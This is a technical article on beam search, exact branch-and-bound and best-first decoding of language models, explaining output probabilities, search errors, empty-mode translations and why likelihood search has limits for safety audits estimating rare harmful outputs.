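# Beam search and other tree-search decoding of language models, and their limits in safety audits

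## Output trees, probabilities and what a safety audit looks for

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. Software usually builds a reply by drawing one piece at a time at random, according to those probabilities. Tree-search decoding algorithms, of which beam search is the standard example, instead compare many possible replies to a prompt and return the most likely one they find. Engineers use them in machine translation and summarisation, where a single good answer is enough. Safety auditors, however, want to learn whether a model can produce a harmful reply, and how often it will. Whether a search for likely replies helps them depends on how the model spreads its probability over all the replies it could give.

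### Tokens and output probability

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Vocabularies range from around 32,000 to 256,000 tokens (Grosse, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Uncertainty-Guided Optimization on Large Language Model Search Trees*). Llama 3 8B Instruct, one of two models that Bell and Fonseca audited for dangerous advice in *Output Scouting* (2024), has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

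At each step the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. They depend on the prompt and on every token already in the reply, so the network computes a new set after each choice. The reply ends when an end-of-sequence token is chosen or the text reaches a length limit.

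A complete reply of this kind is an output. Its output probability is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way:

P(output | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the prompt, p₂ is that of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on up to token T, the last. Because no factor exceeds one, the product shrinks quickly, and almost any long reply is extremely unlikely as an exact string. An output of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a probability of about one in a million. An output of 200 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, even though every token was the most likely choice.

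Computers lose precision with numbers this small, so software adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities:

log P(output | prompt) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

The sum ranks outputs in the same order as the product, and for the 20-token example it is about −13.9 in natural logarithms. Many researchers also divide the sum by T, so that short outputs do not rank higher just because they are short. Bell and Fonseca then convert this average back into a probability, which gives a typical value per token. On that scale the 200-token output scores 0.9 and the 20-token output 0.5, although the longer one is more than a thousand times less likely to occur. A length-normalised probability therefore does not show how often users will see an output.

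### The tree of possible outputs

Grosse and colleagues describe decoding as a search in a tree. The prompt is the root, and each node below it is a prefix, the first part of an output. The root and each prefix have one branch for every token in the vocabulary. A path from the root to a leaf is one complete output. With b tokens and d steps, there are b^d such paths. A vocabulary of 32,000 and 20 steps give about 10^90 outputs, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

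Most of those branches have almost no probability. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token. It converts entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, into the number of equally likely outputs that would be just as uncertain, then takes the Nth root of that number for outputs of N tokens. In the Llama models tested, alignment tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, reduced the branching factor two to five times overall. At the beginning of outputs, it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

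Even this drastic pruning leaves a large tree, since a steady 1.2 choices per token over 200 tokens amounts to about 7 × 10^15 outputs. The measurement also covers only the bulk of the probability, because Yang and colleagues sampled with a setting that drops the least likely tokens at every step, up to a tenth of the next-token probability. Those dropped tokens matter a good deal to an auditor looking for rare replies.

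In *Revealing the Unwritten*, Spinner, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2025) demonstrate software that draws part of the output tree with a probability on each branch. They asked a small DeepSeek model whether human surveillance is good or bad, and the most likely output was a refusal to answer. Less likely branches argued about the Chinese government. The demonstration covers one question and one model and doesn't measure how often such branches occur, but a tester who read only the top output would have seen only the refusal.

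### How decoding schemes change the tree

A decoding scheme is the rule that turns next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so one prompt leads to one output. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, and three common settings adjust the proportions first:

- Temperature divides every logit by a chosen number before the softmax. A number below 1 favours the likely tokens further, and a number above 1 evens out the differences.
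- Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p, and rescales in the same way.

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that a fixed k fits some steps badly. It cuts off good continuations when many are reasonable and lets in poor ones when the model is nearly certain. Top-p adapts because its set of candidate tokens grows and shrinks with the spread of the probabilities.

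Suppose that a user asks whether to ignore a court summons, and that the reply can open with only three tokens. With invented starting probabilities, the schemes give:

| First token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k with k = 2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 90% | 99.3% | 68.4% | 92.8% | 100% |
| It | 7% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 7.2% | 0 |
| Yes | 3% | 0.1% | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |

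If every harmful reply opens with "Yes", a temperature of 0.5 makes that opening about 27 times rarer, and both top-k and greedy decoding remove it. Each scheme changes which outputs a model can produce and how likely they are. Yang and colleagues find aligned models rather insensitive to these settings, because so few plausible tokens remain to cut. That holds for typical outputs, but for a rare output the setting can determine whether it is rare or impossible, so an audit result applies to a model together with its decoding scheme. Plain sampling, the baseline for every method below, draws independent outputs under the model's usual decoding scheme.

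### Behaviours, judges and behaviour probability

In 2024 New York City released a chatbot to help business owners understand local law. Bell and Fonseca recount that people soon caught it giving illegal advice, such as telling employers they may fire a worker who complains of sexual harassment. The chatbot could have worded that advice in many ways, and an auditor would want to know about all of them.

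For this reason, audits look at behaviours, which are sets of outputs that share some property. A judge decides which outputs belong to the set. The judge may be a trained classifier, another language model or a much cruder test. In one test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) only checked whether the output contained a keyword that indicated the behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that scores each output 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. A different threshold would select a different set of outputs and change every number calculated from it.

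Write h(output) = 1 if the judge accepts an output as a case of the behaviour, and 0 if not. The behaviour probability for a given prompt is then a sum over the whole tree:

P(behaviour | prompt) = the sum, over all outputs, of P(output | prompt) × h(output)

The chance that one sampled output shows a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that show it. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it the query risk. The sum can be sizeable even when each output's probability is tiny. Spinner and colleagues illustrate a small-scale version called surface form competition, in which several wordings of one answer share its probability, so each wording looks less likely than the answer is.

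Bell and Fonseca warn against equating low-probability outputs with harmful ones, since many of the dangerous replies they found had a fairly high length-normalised probability. A reply that wrongly tells someone to ignore a summons may need only a few unlikely tokens at the start, after which the rest are predictable. An auditor who wanted the least likely outputs could not rely on taking the least likely token at each step. In Bell and Fonseca's toy example, a first token with probability 0.1 leads to second tokens with probabilities of at least 0.3, for a product of at least 0.03. A likelier first token, with probability 0.2, leads to a second with probability 0.05, for a product of 0.01.

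### Three audit questions

An auditor may want to find one example of a behaviour, estimate how often it occurs, or show that it occurs less often than some rate. Each goal needs different evidence. One example proves that the behaviour is possible, however the auditor found it, as long as the deployed decoding scheme could have produced it. To estimate how often the behaviour occurs, the auditor must also know how likely the method was to find each example. To show that the behaviour stays below some rate, the auditor has to account for the outputs that nobody has examined.

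Plain sampling can serve all three purposes, but it can require a very large number of samples. If the behaviour probability is p, n independent samples all miss the behaviour with probability (1 − p)^n. Bell and Fonseca imagine an auditor limited to 1,000 queries, and they regard a rate of even less than one in 100,000 as a real safety concern for a widely used model. At one in 100,000, that auditor would miss the behaviour 99 times out of 100. Concluding with 95% confidence that a behaviour is rarer than one in a million takes about three million samples without a single case.

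Such rates matter because people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell and colleagues note. In their smaller example, a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce on average one harmful output a day. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. The paper's footnote equates this chance with the average, an approximation that works only for much smaller risks.) At a billion queries a day, the same probability produces an average of a thousand harmful outputs. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets usually hold only hundreds to thousands of queries, so a model can pass every test and still fail soon after release. The harm from a single failure depends on the behaviour. A working recipe for a weapon could harm far more people than a bad answer about a court summons, which harms one person.

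Real users also send different prompts, each with its own behaviour probability. For n prompts with one output each, Jones and colleagues give the chance of at least one case as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Risk can come from unusual prompts or from unusual outputs to ordinary prompts. According to Angell and colleagues, existing safety tests mostly explore the prompts and draw one or a few outputs for each. Search and repeated sampling keep the prompt fixed and explore the outputs.

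### The access that search needs

A search algorithm has to read next-token probabilities at every prefix it visits and make the model continue from prefixes it chooses. An interface that returns only finished text supplies no probabilities, so an auditor with nothing else can only sample. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes such use as black-box access. It places logits and log-probabilities (the logarithms of next-token probabilities) under grey-box access, a middle level below white-box access, which opens up the network's full internals. It also argues that these numbers let evaluators estimate a model's performance directly, without relying on black-box sampling. This is plainly right for a one-word answer, since an evaluator can read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For a long reply, the numbers give the probability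 of one output at a time, and the evaluator still has to add up the probabilities of all the outputs that show the behaviour.

The leading commercial interfaces mostly withhold log-probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells users to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Developers can switch that reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that the layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models ignores requests for log-probabilities. For Claude 4.7 and later, the layer also rejects any temperature below 1 and any top-p other than 0.99, which fixes the decoding scheme. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1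 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why log-probabilities had vanished after Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them, by design.

Outside auditors can negotiate for more access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they often get only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read every probability it computes, and much of the evidence on search and sampling comes from such models. Bell and Fonseca worked with a Llama and a Mistral model, and Angell and colleagues with five models from the Llama, Qwen, Olmo and Phi families. Jones and colleagues could use log-probabilities from Claude because most of them worked at Anthropic.

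## How beam search and exact search look for the most likely output

The most likely output for a prompt is the mode of the model's distribution over outputs. Greedy decoding can miss it because a likely first token may lead only to unlikely continuations. No computer can check every output in a tree that holds 10^90 of them. Beam search follows a fixed number of likely prefixes at once, which improves the odds of finding the mode but doesn't guarantee it. Exact search always finds the mode, by ruling out large parts of the tree without visiting them.

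### Beam search step by step

The method comes from speech recognition. Bruce Lowerre's Harpy system, the subject of a 1976 dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first to use it, and the name "beam search" was current by 1977. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, set out the version for language models as a loop. The number of prefixes that the search keeps is the beam width. Starting from the prompt alone, each round has three steps:

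1. Expand: the model computes next-token probabilities for every prefix in the beam, and the search extends each prefix by every token in the vocabulary.
2. Score: the search adds the log-probability of the new token to the prefix's running total.
3. Prune: the search ranks all the extended prefixes together and keeps only the best, up to the beam width.

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so beam search with a width of 5 generates up to 641,280 candidates at each step and keeps the five with the highest scores. All five may extend the same prefix, because beam search doesn't require keeping a continuation of each one.

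Versions of beam search differ in when they stop. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, a study of neural machine translation (NMT), Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) keep finished outputs in the beam without expanding them and stop once the top entry is finished. No other entry in the beam can then overtake it, because an output cannot become more likely as it grows. The standard version in *Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) runs until every entry is finished or reaches the length limit, so it returns a list of outputs. Cooper and colleagues study passages of a set length and run the loop for that many steps.

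Running the model takes almost all of the computing time, more than 99% in experiments by Meister and colleagues. Each run gives the probabilities of all the next tokens after one prefix. Beam search needs one run per prefix at each step, so a search takes about as much computation as drawing a number of samples equal to the beam width. Cooper and colleagues say their searches with width 20 took about as much computation as 20 samples. Memory use also grows with the width, because the software stores intermediate results for each prefix in the beam.

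*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that beam widths of 2 to 5 are usually enough in practice, and that sampling has become more common for open-ended text. Beam search still suits translation and summarisation, where the length of a good output is fairly predictable, as Wang and colleagues point out.

### A worked tree

Suppose that every output has exactly two tokens and that the first can only be A, B or C:

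| First token | Its probability | Probability of the best second token | Output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 |

Greedy decoding, which is beam search with a width of 1, picks A and ends with an output of probability 0.12. A beam of width 2 keeps A and B after the first step and returns B's best output, which has probability 0.14. It drops C, the least likely opening, even though C's continuation is almost certain. A beam of width 3 keeps all the openings and finds the mode, which has probability 0.2375 and is nearly twice as likely as the greedy output. A search error occurs when the search fails to return the mode, so widths 1 and 2 both result in one here.

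Many harmful replies could resemble C's branch, with an improbable opening followed by predictable text. Beam search compares prefixes before computing how they continue, so it may discard these replies at the opening.

Widening the beam usually helps, but it can lead to a less likely output. Suppose each output has three tokens, and the first is either D, with probability 0.6, or E, with probability 0.4. A search of width 1 keeps D, then adds its best second token, with probability 0.3, and a third with probability 0.9, returning an output with probability 0.162. A search of width 2 also keeps E, which has two possible second tokens with probability 0.5 each. Both of E's two-token prefixes have probability 0.20, so the search keeps them and drops D's best prefix, which has probability 0.18. If the best third token after either of E's prefixes has a probability of only 0.1, the wider search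 returns an output with probability 0.02.

*Beam Search* (2022) describes this problem for search in general and proposes a variant that avoids it. The variant fills the beam one place at a time, so a search of width k + 1 keeps every prefix that a search of width k would keep.

### Exact search by discarding prefixes

Stahlberg and Byrne wanted to know how often beam search misses the most likely output, so they needed a method that always finds it. They combined beam search with depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before it backs up and tries the next. Beam search runs first and produces a complete output, whose probability becomes the bound. Depth-first search then discards any prefix whose probability falls below the bound, and raises the bound whenever it finds a more likely complete output.

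On the tree above, the search can begin with a bound of 0.14, the probability of the output found by beam search with width 2. A has probability 0.40, so the search explores that branch, but it finds no continuation above 0.12 and discards them all. In B's branch, it finds the 0.14 output again. C has probability 0.25, which is also above the bound, and its best continuation has probability 0.2375. No branches remain, so this output is the mode. If C's probability had been 0.13, the search could have discarded it without exploring its continuations, because none of them could have exceeded 0.13.

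The rule is correct because each new token multiplies a prefix's probability by a number no greater than one, so no output can be more probable than a prefix it starts with. Once the search has found an output more probable than a given prefix, the most likely output can't start with that prefix. This technique is called branch and bound. *Branch-and-bound method for calculating Viterbi path in triplet Markov models* (2025) defines it as splitting a search space into branches and discarding a branch when its upper bound is below the lower bound of another.

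Discarding a prefix removes more outputs when the outputs are longer. If the outputs in the example had 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, discarding the two-token prefix at 0.12 would remove about 10^81 outputs. The order in which the search visits prefixes affects only its speed. Stahlberg and Byrne try the end-of-sequence token first at every prefix, since that often produces a complete output early and raises the bound for the rest of the search.

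No such trick can make exact search fast for every model. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the mode is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. The proof starts from one of those problems, deciding whether any assignment of true and false to m variables satisfies a logical formula, and constructs a model that writes m random bits, one for each variable. If the bits satisfy the formula, the output ends there and has probability 2^−m. If they do not, the model adds another random token, which halves the probability. Finding the mode would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution. Pruning barely helps on this model. When no solution exists, every string of m bits is more likely than any complete output, so depth-first search has to visit all 2^m of them.

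Trained language models concentrate their probability much more, and exact search on them often finishes. Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on a full test set of 2,169 sentences without a time limit. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) reduced the memory it needs and ran it on 1,000 instructions with 7-billion-parameter language models, using a single graphics processor. The search is quick when some short output, often the empty one, has a fairly high probability and sets a high bound. When Yoshida and colleagues required outputs of an exact length, the bounds fell so far that they stopped at a length of 12 tokens. An exact search through replies of several hundred tokens would be far harder.

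A fixed cut-off turns the same algorithm into a way of listing outputs. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, used depth-first search to find every output whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. They worked on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the answer is a small grid of coloured cells, and ran each method on 16 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of 400 puzzles. For an 8-billion-parameter model they report:

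| Method | Puzzles with the right answer among the candidates | Candidates per puzzle | Running time (hours:minutes) | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 70.8% | 6.7 | 9:39 | 7.0 GB |
| Four samples per version | 77.3% | 17.6 | 39:47 | 7.0 GB |
| Beam search, width 4 | 79.0% | 34.7 | 37:36 | 14.0 GB |
| Depth-first, cut-off 9% | 76.0% | 9.3 | 9:32 | 7.3 GB |
| Depth-first, cut-off 0.5% | 83.5% | 84.7 | 80:56 | 7.3 GB |

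Depth-first search with the 9% cut-off took a quarter as long as beam search, mainly because it abandons unlikely branches early, whereas beam search keeps its full set of prefixes to the end. The beam search ran in a different software library, and Franzen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the timings.

The task also suits the method unusually well. The model used a vocabulary of only 64 tokens and was trained further on each puzzle's own examples, so a correct answer could easily have a probability of several per cent. A cut-off of 9% can admit at most 11 outputs, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 100%. In free text, a 200-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has an overall probability of about 7 in 10 billion. A cut-off low enough to admit that reply could admit more than a billion outputs.

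### Choosing which prefix to expand next

Beam search moves through the tree level by level. Best-first search instead expands whichever prefix has the highest probability, whatever its length. It keeps the candidates in a priority queue, a data structure that always returns the highest-ranked item. On the worked tree it expands A, B and C in turn, since their probabilities (0.40, 0.35 and 0.25) all exceed those of the outputs found under A and B. It then takes C's output, with probability 0.2375, from the queue and stops. The first complete output taken from the queue is the mode, because everything left is less likely and extending a prefix can't raise its probability.

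*Accelerating Speculative Decoding with Block Diffusion Draft Trees* (2026) applies best-first search to speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. The search uses a priority queue to select the most probable drafts without listing all of them. Each time it removes a prefix from the queue, it adds at most two more: the same prefix with its last token replaced by the next most likely one, and the prefix extended by its most likely next token.

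Drafts are short, but on long outputs the queue can grow exponentially. Meister and colleagues therefore combined best-first search with a beam, allowing at most k prefixes of any one length. They prove that this method never expands more prefixes than ordinary beam search of width k and returns the same outputs, including any errors. On a German-to-English test, it cut the average number of model runs per sentence from 229 to 169 at width 10, and from 9,770 to 1,168 at width 500. However, it uses more memory because it has to hold prefixes of many lengths at once.

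A* search ranks each prefix by its log-probability so far plus an estimate of the highest log-probability that the remaining tokens could add. For the result to be exact, the estimate must be admissible, meaning that it is never lower than the true value. Best-first search is the special case in which the estimate is always zero, which amounts to assuming that the remaining tokens could have probability 1.

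A tighter estimate lets A* open fewer prefixes. Suppose we knew in advance that no second token after A or B has a probability above 0.5. The ceilings for A and B would fall to 0.20 and 0.175, so A* would open C first, find a sequence with probability 0.2375 and stop without opening A or B. Such bounds are hard to get for a language model because the next-token probabilities after a prefix are usually unknown until the model has processed that prefix.

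Grosse and colleagues replace the guaranteed upper bound with an estimate based on experience. Before searching, they describe how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities usually are, using either a simple statistical distribution or a collection of real examples. They then work backwards from the last token. They draw a set of probabilities and take the largest as a plausible value for the best final step. One level up, they multiply each drawn probability by a plausible value for the best continuation after it and take the largest product. They repeat this up to the root. This gives, for every level of the tree, a range of factors by which the best continuation may reduce a prefix's probability.

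The algorithm multiplies each prefix's known probability by many random draws of that factor. At each branching it follows the child with the highest result in the most draws, expands the prefix where this path ends, and updates the estimates above it. It stops when the estimated chance that a better output remains undiscovered drops below a set level, 10% in the experiments. In the small tree, suppose past experience puts the factor anywhere between 0.2 and 1 with equal likelihood. After the search opens A and B, the best output found has probability 0.14. C would beat it with any factor above 0.56. The chance of that is 55%, which is above the 10% level, so the search opens C.

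When GPT-2 wrote 40-token summaries, this method reached an average log-probability of −18.31 after expanding about 138 prefixes, while beam search of width 5 reached −21.33 after expanding 196. This method's outputs were typically about 20 times as likely as those from beam search. It may not be faster, however, because the software expands one prefix per model run, whereas beam search can process a whole beam together.

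The stopping rule also assumes that the probabilities at different prefixes are independent draws from the same source. Grosse and colleagues concede that there are strong reasons to doubt this. Their simpler distribution proved slightly too pessimistic, so the search could stop early. Stopping at 10% therefore gives an estimate that the search has found the mode, whereas depth-first search would prove it.

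### Why length normalisation breaks the pruning rule

Length normalisation divides an output's log-probability by its number of tokens, so the search looks for the output with the highest average log-probability per token instead of the most likely output. It also removes the guarantee that makes pruning safe, which is that adding tokens can't raise the score, because an average can rise when likely tokens follow an unlikely one.

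After one token, C's branch has a normalised probability of 0.25, while B's complete output has a normalised probability of 0.37, the square root of 0.14. A search that applied the pruning rule to normalised scores would therefore discard C, even though C's complete output has a normalised probability of 0.49, the highest in the tree.

Stahlberg and Byrne repair the rule by giving each output length k its own bound on the ordinary log-probability:

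bound for length k = (k + 1) × log P(beam output) / (L + 1)

Here L is the length of the output that beam search found, and the added ones prevent division by zero for the empty output. An output of length k beats the beam's average only if its log-probability exceeds this bound. Ignoring the added ones, suppose beam search found a 10-token output in which each token has probability 0.5, so the whole output has probability 1 in 1,024. A 12-token output needs a probability of only 1 in 4,096 to match that average. If outputs can be up to 12 tokens long, the search therefore has to keep prefixes with probabilities as low as 1 in 4,096, and this threshold falls further as the permitted length grows.

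The looser bounds make the search slower. Stahlberg and Byrne gave up on any sentence that took more than a day on one processor, and their results for exact search under length normalisation cover 48.3% of the test set. Meister and colleagues face the same difficulty with a related score, which adds a fixed reward for each token. Their search stops only when no unfinished prefix could score higher than the best output so far, even if it received every remaining reward. This stopping rule restores the guarantee that the result matches that of beam search under the same score.

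### How often beam search misses the mode

In the best-known measurements, from 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English news sentences into German with a standard translation model of the time and compared each result with the model's most likely translation, found by exact search. Greedy decoding failed to find that translation (a search error) for 73.6% of the sentences. Beam search reduced the error rate to 57.7% at width 10 and 53.6% at width 100, so a search that took ten times as long lowered it by only about four more percentage points.

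They trace many of these errors to beam search comparing only prefixes of the same length. Suppose that a one-token output has a probability of 0.01. At the first step, beam search may drop it in favor of prefixes with a probability of 0.05, even though every one of those prefixes may fall below 0.001 by the time it is complete. The short output's probability already includes all its tokens, while the other prefixes' probabilities include only their first. A wider beam helps only if it is wide enough to keep the short output at that step. Longer source sentences had more errors, as one would expect when the other prefixes have more tokens left to lower their probability.

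The error rates depend as much on the model as on beam search. At width 10, three other translation systems had error rates of 58.4%, 46.0% and 32.1%, and the system that translated best had the lowest rate. The rates also count every miss equally, however close beam search came to the most likely output. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length of the translation to the one beam search had chosen, exact search did not improve the standard quality score. At that fixed length, beam search seems to have come close enough for practical purposes.

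Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on two newer models, the dedicated translation model NLLB-200 and Tower+ 9B, a language model adapted for translation. For all 364 language pairs, the average probability of the output rose from width 1 to width 7, so greedy decoding (width 1) still misses more likely outputs on these models. The gains were larger for languages that Tower+ does not officially support and for those that tend to put the main word of a phrase last. The researchers did not run an exact search to find the most likely outputs, so we don't know how often width 7 misses them too.

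*Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a system for translating into Nawatl, an Indigenous language of Mexico, that cut some words off in the middle. Its developers at first blamed the compression of the model's weights, but the cause was the search. A narrow beam could end on a likely fragment of a word and lose the full word, which scored better overall. Raising the beam width from 4 to 8 removed every such fault from a set of short test phrases. The developers used that set to check their software, so the result gives no general error rate, but it shows that a beam width of 4, at the upper end of the usual range, can fail on a single word.

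### Searches that rank by a reward

Many recent methods use the same tree and loop as beam search but rank prefixes by something other than likelihood. The ranking often comes from a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge the steps of a partial solution. *A\*-Decoding* (2025) uses such a model in A\* search to supply both the score so far and the estimate of what remains. Grosse and colleagues also mention Monte Carlo tree search, which explores by trial runs and can use rewards that exist only for complete outputs, such as whether a program passes its tests. An auditor who ranks prefixes by a judge's score is doing the same kind of search.

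When a paper reports that beam search improves a model's answers, the improvement may come from the reward model, so an auditor may learn little from it about searching for likely outputs. A high-reward output can still be unlikely, so the search has to record each output's probability separately from its reward.

Reward-based search can fail as the beam widens because a reward model's scores contain random error, and the highest of many noisy scores is probably too high. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) shows mathematically that this overestimate grows with the number of candidates and can eventually exceed the real difference in quality between a correct path and a wrong one. Likelihood search has no such noise, since it scores candidates by the model's computed probability, which is the quantity it is meant to maximise.

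Beam search may need an enormous beam even when its scores have no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which beam search uses a correctly computed value function to score how promising each prefix is, yet still discards every output with the right first token. For outputs of H tokens, this happens at any beam width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), which is about half a million prefixes when H is 40.

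## Why the most likely output is often unrepresentative

The likelihood searches described so far all try to find the mode, the model's most likely output. An auditor who finds it may learn little about what the model usually writes, because the mode can be unlike almost everything else the model produces. In many translation models, for example, the most likely translation of a sentence contains no words.

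### The mode and the typical output

Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), uses a biased coin to distinguish the mode, or most likely result, from a typical one. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. Heads is more likely on every toss, so the most likely sequence is 100 heads. Its probability is 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^−23, so in practice nobody will ever see it. A particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is even less likely, at about 5.9 × 10^−30, but there are about 1.4 × 10^28 such sequences, and together they account for about 8% of the probability. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads account for about 97%.

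An output is typical if its log-probability is close to the average for randomly sampled outputs. (This average is the negative of the entropy.) For 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the average is −67.3 in natural logarithms, which is also the log-probability of any sequence with exactly 60 heads. The most likely sequence is all heads, but its log-probability of −51.1 is too far above the average for it to be typical.

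Another of Yoshida's examples shows the same effect with words. A program writes four-word sentences, choosing each word independently. At each position, one common word has a probability of 10% and 90 rare words have a probability of 1% each. The most likely sentence consists of the four common words and has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but 66% of sentences contain no common words, so the mode is a poor guide to the program's vocabulary.

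The mode can also be better than a typical output. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model that writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with a probability of 10%. A typical story has about 10 misspellings, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this probability as 10^−100, which is the probability that every word is misspelled.) The most likely story has no misspellings, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. A search for the mode would therefore miss a fault that almost every reader would notice.

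### Empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find their English-to-German model's most likely translation of each test sentence. For 51.8% of the sentences, it was the empty output, which consists of only the end-of-sequence token. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, beam search of width 10 scored 30.3 and exact search scored 2.1. Beam search never returned an empty translation, while the translations from exact search came to only 6% of the expected length.

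The mode was empty most often for long sentences, including almost all of those above 40 tokens. Three other translation systems had empty modes for 47.7%, 41.2% and 25.8% of the sentences, and the system that translated best had the lowest rate.

Beam search scores well on neural translation models partly because it misses the mode, the single most likely output. As the beam widens, it makes fewer search errors, but the translations become too short and BLEU falls, a problem researchers call the beam search curse. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that these models need just the right number of search errors, which they find highly unsatisfactory.

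### Why short outputs win

An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each added token lowers it. The empty output's probability is just that of the end-of-sequence token at the first step. If that is 1 in 10,000, a translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 becomes less likely than the empty output once it reaches 26 tokens.

Good translations also share the total probability. A sentence that allows 14 independent choices between two wordings has 16,384 good translations. If they are equally likely, none has a probability above 1 in 16,384, so an empty output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is more likely than any of them.

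Yoshida found this pattern in a Chinese-to-English model whose most likely output was empty for 57.7% of 2,002 sentences. For one of them, a headline about bombs at Thai tourist sites, the empty output had a probability of about 1 in 2,700, while the best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had about 1 in 15,000. Across the test set, longer Chinese sentences had a slightly lower probability of an empty output, but that output was more often the most likely one. The length explanation predicts both results, since the number of good translations grows with sentence length much faster than the probability of the empty one declines.

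Forbidding the empty output doesn't remove the bias. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the results were still only 30% to 50% of its length. They then compared several ways of controlling length on the sentences for which these slower searches finished:

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the human translation |
|---|---|---|
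| Beam search, width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact search | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact search with length normalisation | 36.4 | 1.03 |
| Exact search at the length of the human translation | 37.9 | 1.01 |

Among translations of the right length, then, the most likely one is good, and slightly better than what beam search finds. The problem arises when the search compares outputs of different lengths. However, the subset is easier than the full test set, since ordinary exact search scores much higher on it. Also, nobody knows the length of the human translation in advance.

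### Whether a bad mode means a bad model

Stahlberg and Byrne attribute the ranking of an empty output first to the model's failure to learn that a translation should carry over the meaning of the source. They cite earlier arguments that standard training underestimates the gap in probability between a correct translation and a shorter one. They regard length normalisation as a rule of thumb that does not correct the fault, since exact search with it still scored below beam search.

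Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blame the practice of judging a model by its mode, the single most likely output. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding is the usual name for searching for the mode. They trained translation models between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, then drew 1,000 samples per sentence from the models' unmodified probabilities. On the test sets, those samples together covered an average of 6.9% to 9.1% of the probability for German and less than 1% for the other two languages. For 87.3% of the Sinhala-to-English sentences, all 1,000 samples were different.

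Beam search often chose translations that were rare among the model's samples. Its choice appeared in the samples for fewer than half of the German test sentences and fewer than a tenth of the Nepali and Sinhala ones. Empty translations were also rare. At least one appeared for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair, and those sentences averaged 1.2 empty translations per 1,000 samples.

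Eikema and Aziz also compared samples and beam outputs with human translations kept out of training. The samples were roughly the right length and, in most cases, had similar patterns of words and word order. Beam outputs were usually too short, and their wording matched the training data less well. The models had thus learned a good deal about translation that wasn't visible in their most likely outputs.

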